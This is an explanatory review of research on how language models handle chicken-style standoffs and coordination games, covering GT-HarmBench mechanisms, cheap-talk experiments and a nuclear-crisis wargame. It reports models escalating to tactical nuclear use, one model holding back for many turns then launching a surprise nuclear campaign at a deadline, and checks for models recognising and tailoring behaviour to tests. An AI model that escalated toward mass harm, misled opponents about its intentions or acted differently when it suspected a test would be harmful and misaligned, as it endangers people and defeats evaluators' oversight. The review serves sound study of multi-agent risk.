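Now suppose the device draws one of three cards with equal probability. One card tells both players to swerve. Another tells the first player to swerve and the second to go straight, and the third card reverses those roles. No card leads to a crash if both players follow it, so each player averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3, or 5.

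Whether the players will obey depends on what each can infer from her own instruction:

| Instruction | What she infers about the other player | Payoff if she obeys | Payoff if she disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Will certainly swerve | 7 | 6 |
| Swerve | Equally likely to swerve or go straight | 4 | 3.5 |

She does better by obeying in both cases, and the same is true of the other player.

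The instructions have to be private. If both players could see the card, each would want to go straight whenever it had both of them swerving. A public coin toss to decide who yields would work, but it would give each player only 4.5 on average, less than the mixed equilibrium. (In the battle of the sexes a public toss is enough, because there is nothing to gain from an outcome in which both yield.)

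The device can also have both players swerve more than a third of the time. A player who hears "swerve" will obey as long as she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will go straight, the same threshold as in the mixed equilibrium. Both players can therefore swerve in half the draws, with each player swerving alone in a quarter of them. Each then averages 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both of them in this game.

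If the crash is worse, the device can recommend that both players swerve even more often. In the drivers' example from the first section, where the threshold is 10%, it could do so in up to 82% of draws. But it can't do so every time, because a player who knows that both sides always hear "swerve" knows she can safely go straight.

### Five mechanisms in GT-HarmBench

Cobben and colleagues tested five ways of improving outcomes by adding a sentence or two to each story:

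| Mechanism | What the addition tells the model |
|---|---|
| Message | The other party says it intends to take a certain action |
| Contract | A binding agreement commits the other party to that action |
| Mediator | An independent expert privately recommends an action to you |
| Penalties | Both parties have signed a contract, and you will pay heavily if you don't take the action |
| Payments | The other party will pay you for taking the action |

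They wrote each addition in four styles: a conversational one, a formal one, one that stressed trustworthiness and one that made a moral appeal. They then tested the six models on every scenario with each of the 20 versions.

The action in the prompt always comes from the outcome with the highest Nash social welfare, which is the product of the two players' gains over their worst payoffs. In at least 94% of the chicken scenarios, that outcome is mutual swerving. In those scenarios, the message and the contract, the only two of the five methods that backfired, say that the other party will swerve, while the mediator, the penalty and the payment push the model itself to swerve.

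### Why promises to swerve led to crashes

If a selfish player believed the message or the contract, it would go straight every time, since that is the best response to an opponent who swerves. But the benchmark gave both players the same promise, so every scenario would have ended in a crash if both had acted on it.

Even when a contract guaranteed that the other side would swerve, the models passed up the chance to exploit it in a large share of cases. The crash rate was 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. If a model's answers for the two parties were independent, these rates would mean that it went straight in about 62% of its answers with contracts and 51% with messages. The true figures would be lower if these models, like Grok in the main test, tend to give both sides the same advice. They can't be lower than the crash rates, because every crash takes two aggressive answers.

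Contracts may have had the larger effect because they are more believable. A stated intention leaves some doubt, and even mild doubt can justify swerving. The message may also have prompted the models to reciprocate. In the conversational version of the message, the sender explains the choice by appealing to the organisation's values, whereas the contract mentions monitoring and financial penalties. The crash rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

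The result doesn't show that binding contracts cause crashes. The model advising party A was told that party B had to swerve, but the model advising party B wasn't told that B had signed anything. Each crash therefore required both parties to break contracts that their own advisers hadn't been told about. If contracts actually bound both parties, both would swerve. If only one party were bound, the other could safely go straight, and the outcome would be either a pure equilibrium or mutual swerving.

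The finding is still relevant to deployed agents. An agent known for always swerving gives its opponents much the same information as the message does, and these models exploited that information fairly often. They did so while advising someone else, with nothing to gain themselves.

### A mediator that tells both sides to swerve

The mediator had the best overall results, raising utilitarian accuracy across all six games from 0.62 to 0.93, while contracts raised it by only 0.03. Cobben and colleagues describe the mediator as giving correlated recommendations based on a known randomising device, as in a correlated equilibrium. But in their published prompts, they tell the model only that a respected mediator recommends a particular action, and don't mention probabilities or what the other party has heard.

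In chicken, the mediator almost always recommends that both players swerve. This can't be a correlated equilibrium, since a player who understood this pattern would expect the other to swerve and would go straight. The recommendation works only if the models have no information about how the mediator chooses, or if they follow its advice regardless.

The test therefore measures compliance with expert advice. In chicken, a model that always complied would get almost the same scores as one that always swerves. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt's claim that the recommended action is good for the wider system, which gives the model a reason as well as an instruction. A mediator that sometimes recommended going straight would help to separate obedience from concern for the outcome. If models followed that advice just as readily, the improvement would reflect obedience more than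 concern.

A fairer test of Aumann's idea would give the models the probabilities and draw a new card for each game. The informative cases would be those in which a model is told "swerve" and the other side may have been told "straight". Obeying is then in the model's interest, but only if it expects the other side to obey too.

Penalties and payments change the players' incentives. In Aumann's example, going straight against a swerver earns only 1 more than swerving does, so any penalty above 1 for going straight makes swerving the better choice whatever the other player does. In the benchmark's prompts, the sums are "substantial" but unspecified, and the payment offer includes a statement that the recommended action will be more profitable. A model that maximizes its own payoff should swerve if it treats these terms as true, so a high rate of swerving under these two mechanisms would be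 weak evidence of deference.

### The same additions in the battle of the sexes

A promise that causes crashes in chicken should help in the battle of the sexes. Suppose both parties read that the other will choose Bach. Each does best by choosing Bach too, so they match and both promises come true, even though neither side knows about its own promise. The two sides' prompts only need to refer to the same match, which the benchmark's rule is meant to ensure.

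Players also have more reason to follow the mediator in the battle of the sexes. If it recommends Bach to both players and each expects the other to comply, neither gains by disobeying. But the benchmark gives the player who prefers Stravinsky no reason to believe that the other player has heard the same advice.

The size of the improvement in the battle of the sexes is hard to judge. Cobben and colleagues report crash rates for chicken, but their overall results for the mechanisms pool all six games. The battle of the sexes makes up only 9% of the scenarios, so it could account for nearly all of the failures left in the mediator's pooled figure of 0.93. That figure implies only that the match rate is at least about 24%, which is too low to show any improvement by these models.

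### When models write their own messages

In the benchmark, Cobben and colleagues wrote the promises. When models write to each other, the results are less dramatic and often disappointing.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10, 7 and 0. In half the games, each player sent one message before choosing. The prompts were in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, and each player had a cooperative or selfish character unknown to the other player.

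Messages did not reliably help. In Vietnamese, Llama pairs earned at least as much with messages as without them. In English and Arabic, they often did slightly worse with messages, especially in one-shot games. The uncertainty is large because each combination of settings was run only ten times. A match rate of 50% measured over ten games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

Without messages, GPT-4o pairs in the ten-round version went from almost never matching to matching a moderate share of the time. With messages, they improved only slightly and ended up matching less often than pairs that couldn't talk. This may be because each player kept announcing its own favourite, as people tend to do when both can speak. Messages in the one-shot games averaged 200 to 420 characters, which is long enough to contain a plan, but the extra length doesn't help if the two players' plans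 conflict.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit from messages in single rounds of the snowdrift game. The study tested pairs of GPT-4o players under eight conditions, including silence, messages in English, and strings of ten numbers whose meaning the players would have to work out. Each combination of condition and player characters ran 50 times. Pairs cooperated much less when they included a selfish player, but the type of message made no discernible difference.

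The payoffs printed in the paper, however, make the game a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken. They are 5 for going straight against a swerver, 3 for mutual swerving, 1 for a crash and 0 for swerving alone, so a crash has a higher payoff than swerving alone. (Reading the numbers as penalties reverses the two actions but still gives a prisoner's dilemma.) This may be a misprint that swaps the 0 and the 1. If GPT-4o was given these numbers, a selfish player would have had no reason to respond to messages, and the experiment isn't evidence about chicken.

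A multi-model paper from October with the same main title, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), found that the effect of messages in one-shot games varies from model to model. Mistral Large mostly ignored them. With two exceptions, cooperative characters cooperated almost every time and selfish ones almost never did, whatever messages the players sent. In chicken, a cooperative character and a selfish one would reach a pure equilibrium without sending any messages, while two selfish characters would crash every time.

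The most favourable evidence for messages comes from repeated play. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired copies of four small open-weight models for ten rounds of snowdrift and three other games. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be. In half of the games, each player wrote a one-sentence message before every round, and neither saw the other's until both had written.

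Without messages, two of the models played snowdrift very badly. In 583 of 600 pairs, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions after every round. In 88% of those pairs they switched in step, so they both swerved in one round and crashed in the next. That pattern alone implies crashes in about 43% of all Qwen's rounds. Granite 3.3 8B did much the same. The copies would never have crashed if they had alternated out of step, but two copies that start with the same action and react identically to the same history always stay in step.

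Messages largely stopped this. Averaged over the four models, the rate of switching in snowdrift fell by 51.6 percentage points, and mutual swerving became at least 26 points more common. Promises had the opposite effect in GT-HarmBench. One difference is that a player who exploits a promise in a repeated game can expect retaliation in the next round. Another is that two of the models played so badly without messages, crashing every other round, that almost any steady habit would have been an improvement. Neither applies to a strong model that plays once and already swerves.

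### Talking is not enough to break the tie

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tested whether more conversation would help in single games of chicken. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and told both players to aim for a pure equilibrium, so each should have been willing to yield if the other went straight. The messages were coherent and mostly argued for an equilibrium, but the pairs still struggled to reach one, even after several rounds.

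The players had to agree on who would yield, and two copies of a model that reason alike can easily make the same offer or the same demand, so stubbornness doesn't explain this result well. Fine-tuning (further training on the games) helped players settle on one equilibrium in other games that have several, but it wasn't enough in chicken.

A third model, acting as game designer, failed when untrained, but after fine-tuning its pairs converged fully on a pure equilibrium. It could see both players' information, give them shared or separate instructions, and change the number of message rounds. Huh and Mohapatra call the changes the fine-tuned designer made surprisingly minimal. Like Aumann's device, the designer stands outside the game and can tell the two players different things. But it didn't have to make obedience worthwhile for selfish players, because these players already had instructions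 to seek an equilibrium.

The solution also worked with new partners. With the designer's changes and two rounds of messages, players from separate training runs reached a pure equilibrium, as did pairs in which only one player had extra training. This matters for agents from different companies, which can't rely on having learned the same habits.

### One speaker, or one player who moves first

Letting only one player send a message is the simplest way to make two identical players act differently, and it worked best for people in the battle of the sexes. None of these studies compares one-way with two-way messages between models. GT-HarmBench doesn't test one-way communication either, because both models only receive messages and neither sends one.

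One-way messages should be less useful in chicken than in the battle of the sexes, where a speaker who wants to match has no reason to mislead. In chicken, a player who plans to swerve still wants the other to swerve, because she would then earn 6 instead of 2 in Aumann's example. She therefore has a reason to say she will go straight whatever she intends to do, and a sensible listener will discount the threat.

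Moving first removes that doubt. If one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before responding, the first can go straight in chicken, and the second does best by swerving. In the battle of the sexes, the first can pick the option they prefer, and the second does best by going along. Selfish players should therefore never crash or end up in different places, although the first mover does better.

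These studies don't report how models play chicken when the players move in turn. GT-HarmBench's contracts come closest, since they put the model in the position of a second mover whose opponent has already swerved. A more useful test of deference would be to tell the model that the contract binds the other party to go straight. Any selfish player would then swerve to avoid a crash, and a model that went straight would be choosing to crash.

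## What one-shot choices say about standoffs between agents

Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 swerve in about 98% of their individual answers to GT-HarmBench's chicken stories. Two agents that swerve this often will almost never crash into each other, but an opponent who expects this can go straight and win nearly every time.

### What a predictable yielder gives away

Take the payoffs from the drivers' example: 1 for going straight against a swerver, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash. Against a model that swerves 98% of the time, the opponent's two options earn, on average:

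- going straight: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78
- swerving: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1) = −0.02

Going straight against the model earns 0.80 more per game than swerving. This advantage shrinks as the model swerves less often, and it disappears when the model swerves 90% of the time, at which point both options earn −0.1 per game.

When its opponent goes straight instead of swerving, the model's average payoff falls by 1.20, from 0.02 to −1.18, while the opponent's rises by only 0.80. The 0.40 difference is the players' combined average loss from the 2% of games in which neither swerves.

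Being known to yield is less risky for a model in the battle of the sexes. With the concert payoffs, if the partner expects the model to give way, the partner gets 10 and the model gets 7. Without that expectation, both risk getting nothing.

An opponent needs to know which model it faces before it can exploit a tendency to yield in chicken. The average model in GT-HarmBench went straight in 6.5% to 16.5% of its answers, depending on how many of the unclassified outcomes were crashes. That range includes the 10% threshold. With the drivers' payoffs, going straight is clearly the better choice against Opus, but it might not be against a model drawn at random from the 15.

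Cobben and colleagues also scored mixed pairs by combining one model's answer for the first party with another model's answer for the second. This required no new runs, because no model is told which model it is facing. In chicken, Opus's utilitarian accuracy fell by 8 points when it was paired with other models instead of itself, while Qwen3 8B's rose by 19. The scores measure the pair's total payoff, so they show that cautious models do worse in mixed pairs but not how much their partners gain at their expense.

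### Choosing agents that insist

A user who can choose an agent's temperament has a reason to choose a stubborn one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises Thomas Schelling's argument that to make a credible threat, a person needs strength but must also communicate resolve and limit her own later options. A driver who visibly locks her steering wheel does both, and leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. Delegating to an agent that never backs down can have the same effect if the other side knows about it and the user can't step in at the last moment.

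In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne cites their earlier survey experiments, which suggest that a threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because humans have less control over it.

Every user has the same reason to choose an agent that insists. Suppose each user picks an agent that either always insists or always yields, and the agents meet at random. If a share *s* of them insist, a fraction *s*² of encounters end in a crash, in which both users lose 10. The gains and losses from one-sided yielding cancel out, so the average user's payoff is −10*s*². When 10% of agents insist, 1% of encounters are crashes and the average loss is 0.1. At 50%, a quarter are crashes and the average loss is 2.5. At 100%, every encounter is a crash and every user loses 10 each time.

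In principle this corrects itself, because an insisting agent does better than a yielding one only while fewer than 10% of the other agents insist. Above that share, users have a reason to switch back to yielding agents.

But users may not suffer all the harm from a crash. If customers or bystanders lose 7 of the 10 points, the user's own crash payoff is −3, and the chicken formula raises the threshold from 10% to 33%. Crashes then settle at 11% of encounters instead of 1%. Many users can also switch at once, because a developer that makes its model more assertive changes every copy. If that model runs half of all agents, a quarter of encounters will be between two copies of it.

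*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists commitment problems and selection pressures among the risk factors in multi-agent systems. Both apply to standoffs, since an agent can win by being unable to back down, and users will tend to keep agents that win. Cobben and colleagues, who build on that report, point out that competent and well-intentioned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together. Human societies developed treaties, contracts and regulators partly to prevent this, but AI agents typically operate without them.

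### Whether yielding is a general trait

If models swerve because they are generally willing to give way, they should also give way in other games. Cobben and colleagues report some tendency for models that defect in the prisoner's dilemma to defect in chicken too. Across the 15 models, mutual cooperation in the dilemma and mutual swerving in chicken correlate at about 0.49.

Grok 4.1 Fast and the two Qwen3 models account for nearly all of the correlation between cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and swerving in chicken. Among the other 12 models, the correlation is only about 0.08. A few models may be aggressive in general, but Qwen3 30B's two scores may look more alike than its choices are, because it gives many unreadable answers, which count as failures in both games.

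Affonso looked at bargaining, where yielding means asking for less. In a Nash demand game, each player claims a share of a sum, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than the whole. A large claim, like going straight in chicken, succeeds only if the other player gives way. The models' demands fell between 32% and 51% of the sum when they played against other models. Affonso concludes that a model's cooperation rate doesn't predict how much it demands.

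Affonso's own figures suggest that this is slightly overstated. Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones in the study, demanded 32% to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models, which include the least cooperative, demanded more. A general trait would predict a difference in this direction, but the difference is small compared with the 48-fold range in cooperation. The games were also repeated, so a modest demand may reflect earlier rounds.

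GPT-5.2 swerves reliably in chicken, but in GT-HarmBench's battle of the sexes scenarios it matched its own copy only 40% of the time and other models about 62% of the time. A rate above 50% requires one player to lean towards insisting on its own option and the other towards giving way, so GPT-5.2 must lean the opposite way from most of its partners. GPT-5 Nano matched other models only about 44% of the time, so it probably leans the same way as most of them. In this game, mixed pairs generally matched more often than pairs of copies, which Cobben and colleagues attribute to two copies both insisting on their own options. If most models do insist, GPT-5.2 tends to give way.

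That would mean GPT-5.2 yields in both games, but only when it reads a story. When it saw only the payoff tables, it still swerved in chicken but probably insisted on its preferred outcome in the battle of the sexes, so yielding doesn't seem to be a very general trait of the model.

### Nuclear crises between models

Longer simulated conflicts have produced much more aggressive play. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran simulated countries, and several tended to escalate. Payne also cites *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), which found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis, and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed it. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

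Payne's own study is more useful here because two of its three models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also in GT-HarmBench, where both nearly always swerved. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, is older than the Claude models in the benchmark.

Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline written into the scenario.

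Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. They formed an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical ranks.

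| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Won, open-ended | Won, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* refers to threats. Both figures appear in Payne's paper, and both fit 20 games out of 21.)

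The models rarely backed down. After one model took a nuclear-level action, anything from an alert to a strike, its opponent moved to a lower level only 25% of the time. After tactical nuclear use or worse, it did so 18% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2's games illustrate both readings of restraint. When it played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Against rivals in open-ended games, it lost every time. Its opponents learned that it announced restraint and usually did what it announced, so they escalated without expecting much of a response. This is the exploitation calculation applied over many turns, which gave opponents time to discover the habit.

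GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and won six of its eight contests against rivals. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn before the deadline against an opponent that had expected only conventional attacks. Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

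The reversal is striking, but it comes from only 12 contests. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided (none of four against six of eight) would occur about 6% of the time. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

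### Why the same models could act differently

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash swerve in chicken but use nuclear weapons in Payne's simulation. The models could have the same dispositions in both, because the rules of chicken and the rules of the simulation reward different behaviour.

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins outright. If both sides escalate equally, both lose forces and neither gains ground. Escalating further therefore helps a side's territory whatever the other side does, so a turn is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to chicken. Payne also compares the simultaneous moves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On GT-HarmBench's bare payoff tables, both of these models defected in the prisoner's dilemma and swerved in chicken.

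In Payne's game, the nearest equivalent of a crash is both sides choosing full strategic war in the same turn. None of the 21 games ended that way, and each produced a winner. Even a tactical nuclear exchange would be a catastrophe in real life, but under these rules a side could go through one and still win. A concession gives up ground to the opponent, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The game has no equivalent of mutual swerving for both sides to aim for.

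Repetition also matters because a leader who yields in one turn faces an opponent who remembers it in the next, while a model that yields in a one-shot game loses only that game. The models in Payne's study often gave the opponent's memory as a reason for refusing to back down. At a deadline there are again no later turns to consider, but a side that is losing by then has little left to protect by holding back.

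The prompts also gave the models a character to play. One leader was worried about looking weak, while the other was an ambitious risk-taker who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. In experiments on simpler games, descriptions like these were enough to change how often models cooperated.

Payne anticipates the objection that such a Cold War setting primes the models to escalate. He replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the three models behaved very differently when given the same prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts don't explain the differences between models, but the prompts may still have made all three more aggressive. Ruling that out would require a comparison with neutral leaders.

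Random accidents also raised the level of violence. The program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and 86% of games had at least one such accident. The simulation imposed these more severe actions, though Jacobs describes them as the models' choices in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and the expanded campaign in the other, while Gemini chose its one full launch deliberately.

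Jacobs also quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. The chicken results complicate that idea, because most of the leading models avoid a disaster that lowers their score. The results don't show whether the models would give the same weight to a disaster that didn't affect their score, and Payne's results are not encouraging. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of such escalation is still unknown.

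### How far to trust the benchmark

Cobben and colleagues defend their use of simple one-shot games by arguing that longer conflicts are built out of them, and that it is informative if models choose badly even when timing, reputation and private information play no part. This argument works for failures but is much weaker for the models' success at swerving, because passing an easy test doesn't show that a model will pass a harder one. GPT-5.2's record under Payne's deadlines is a reason not to assume that it will. Cobben and colleagues also describe repeated and sequential play as different settings that their design doesn't capture.

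The benchmark has models advise a party instead of acting for themselves, to separate strategic reasoning from questions about agency. This makes the results less informative about standoffs between agents, because a deployed agent may have instructions to win, a record of past encounters and information about its opponent, while the benchmark's adviser has none of these.

The machine-written scenarios are a bigger concern for chicken than for the other games. The template given to GPT-5.1 labeled the two options "safe" and "aggressive" and described mutual aggression as disastrous. A later filter kept only realistic, high-stakes safety dilemmas. Swerving therefore probably looks like the responsible choice as well as the cautious one, and a model that tends to give responsible advice could score well without considering the opponent.

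Human readers could usually identify the intended game, and a program confirmed the order of the payoffs, but neither check shows that the two options sound equally respectable. The bare tables address this concern better because they remove the wording, and most of the leading models still swerved. GPT-5.1 helped write the test it took, but it doesn't seem to have benefited much, since its overall score of 0.64 is close to the average of 0.61.

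Cobben and colleagues point out that the models' ranking stays stable when the payoffs change. This supports comparisons between models, but it doesn't make the payoffs a realistic measure of how bad a crash would be, and the exploitation calculation depends on that. If swerving alone were nearly as bad as crashing, an agent that always swerved would be accepting a large loss to avoid one only slightly larger.

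Signs that the models suspected a test were as rare in the other games as in chicken. Across all six games, a judge model flagged such signs in nine of 2,666 reasoning samples, or 0.34%. No model's rate exceeded 2%, and seven of the nine cases came from the prisoner's dilemma. This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't openly tailoring their choices to a test.

The judge's finding is weaker evidence that the models took the scenarios for real. The judge checked for models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it, so a model that noticed the test and carried on as usual might not have counted. The leading models were also good at naming the underlying game, so they can at least recognise a textbook problem behind the story.

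Finally, the results describe specific model versions, which developers keep replacing. Google and xAI withdrew Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. Affonso had already tested successors to other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Affonso's results show how much cooperation can change when a newer model replaces an older one. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Swerving may be more stable, since it can be in an agent's own interest, but nobody has tracked it across model generations in the same way. A company that relies on an agent's caution would need to retest it after each update, both against a copy of itself and against opponents that insist on getting their way.
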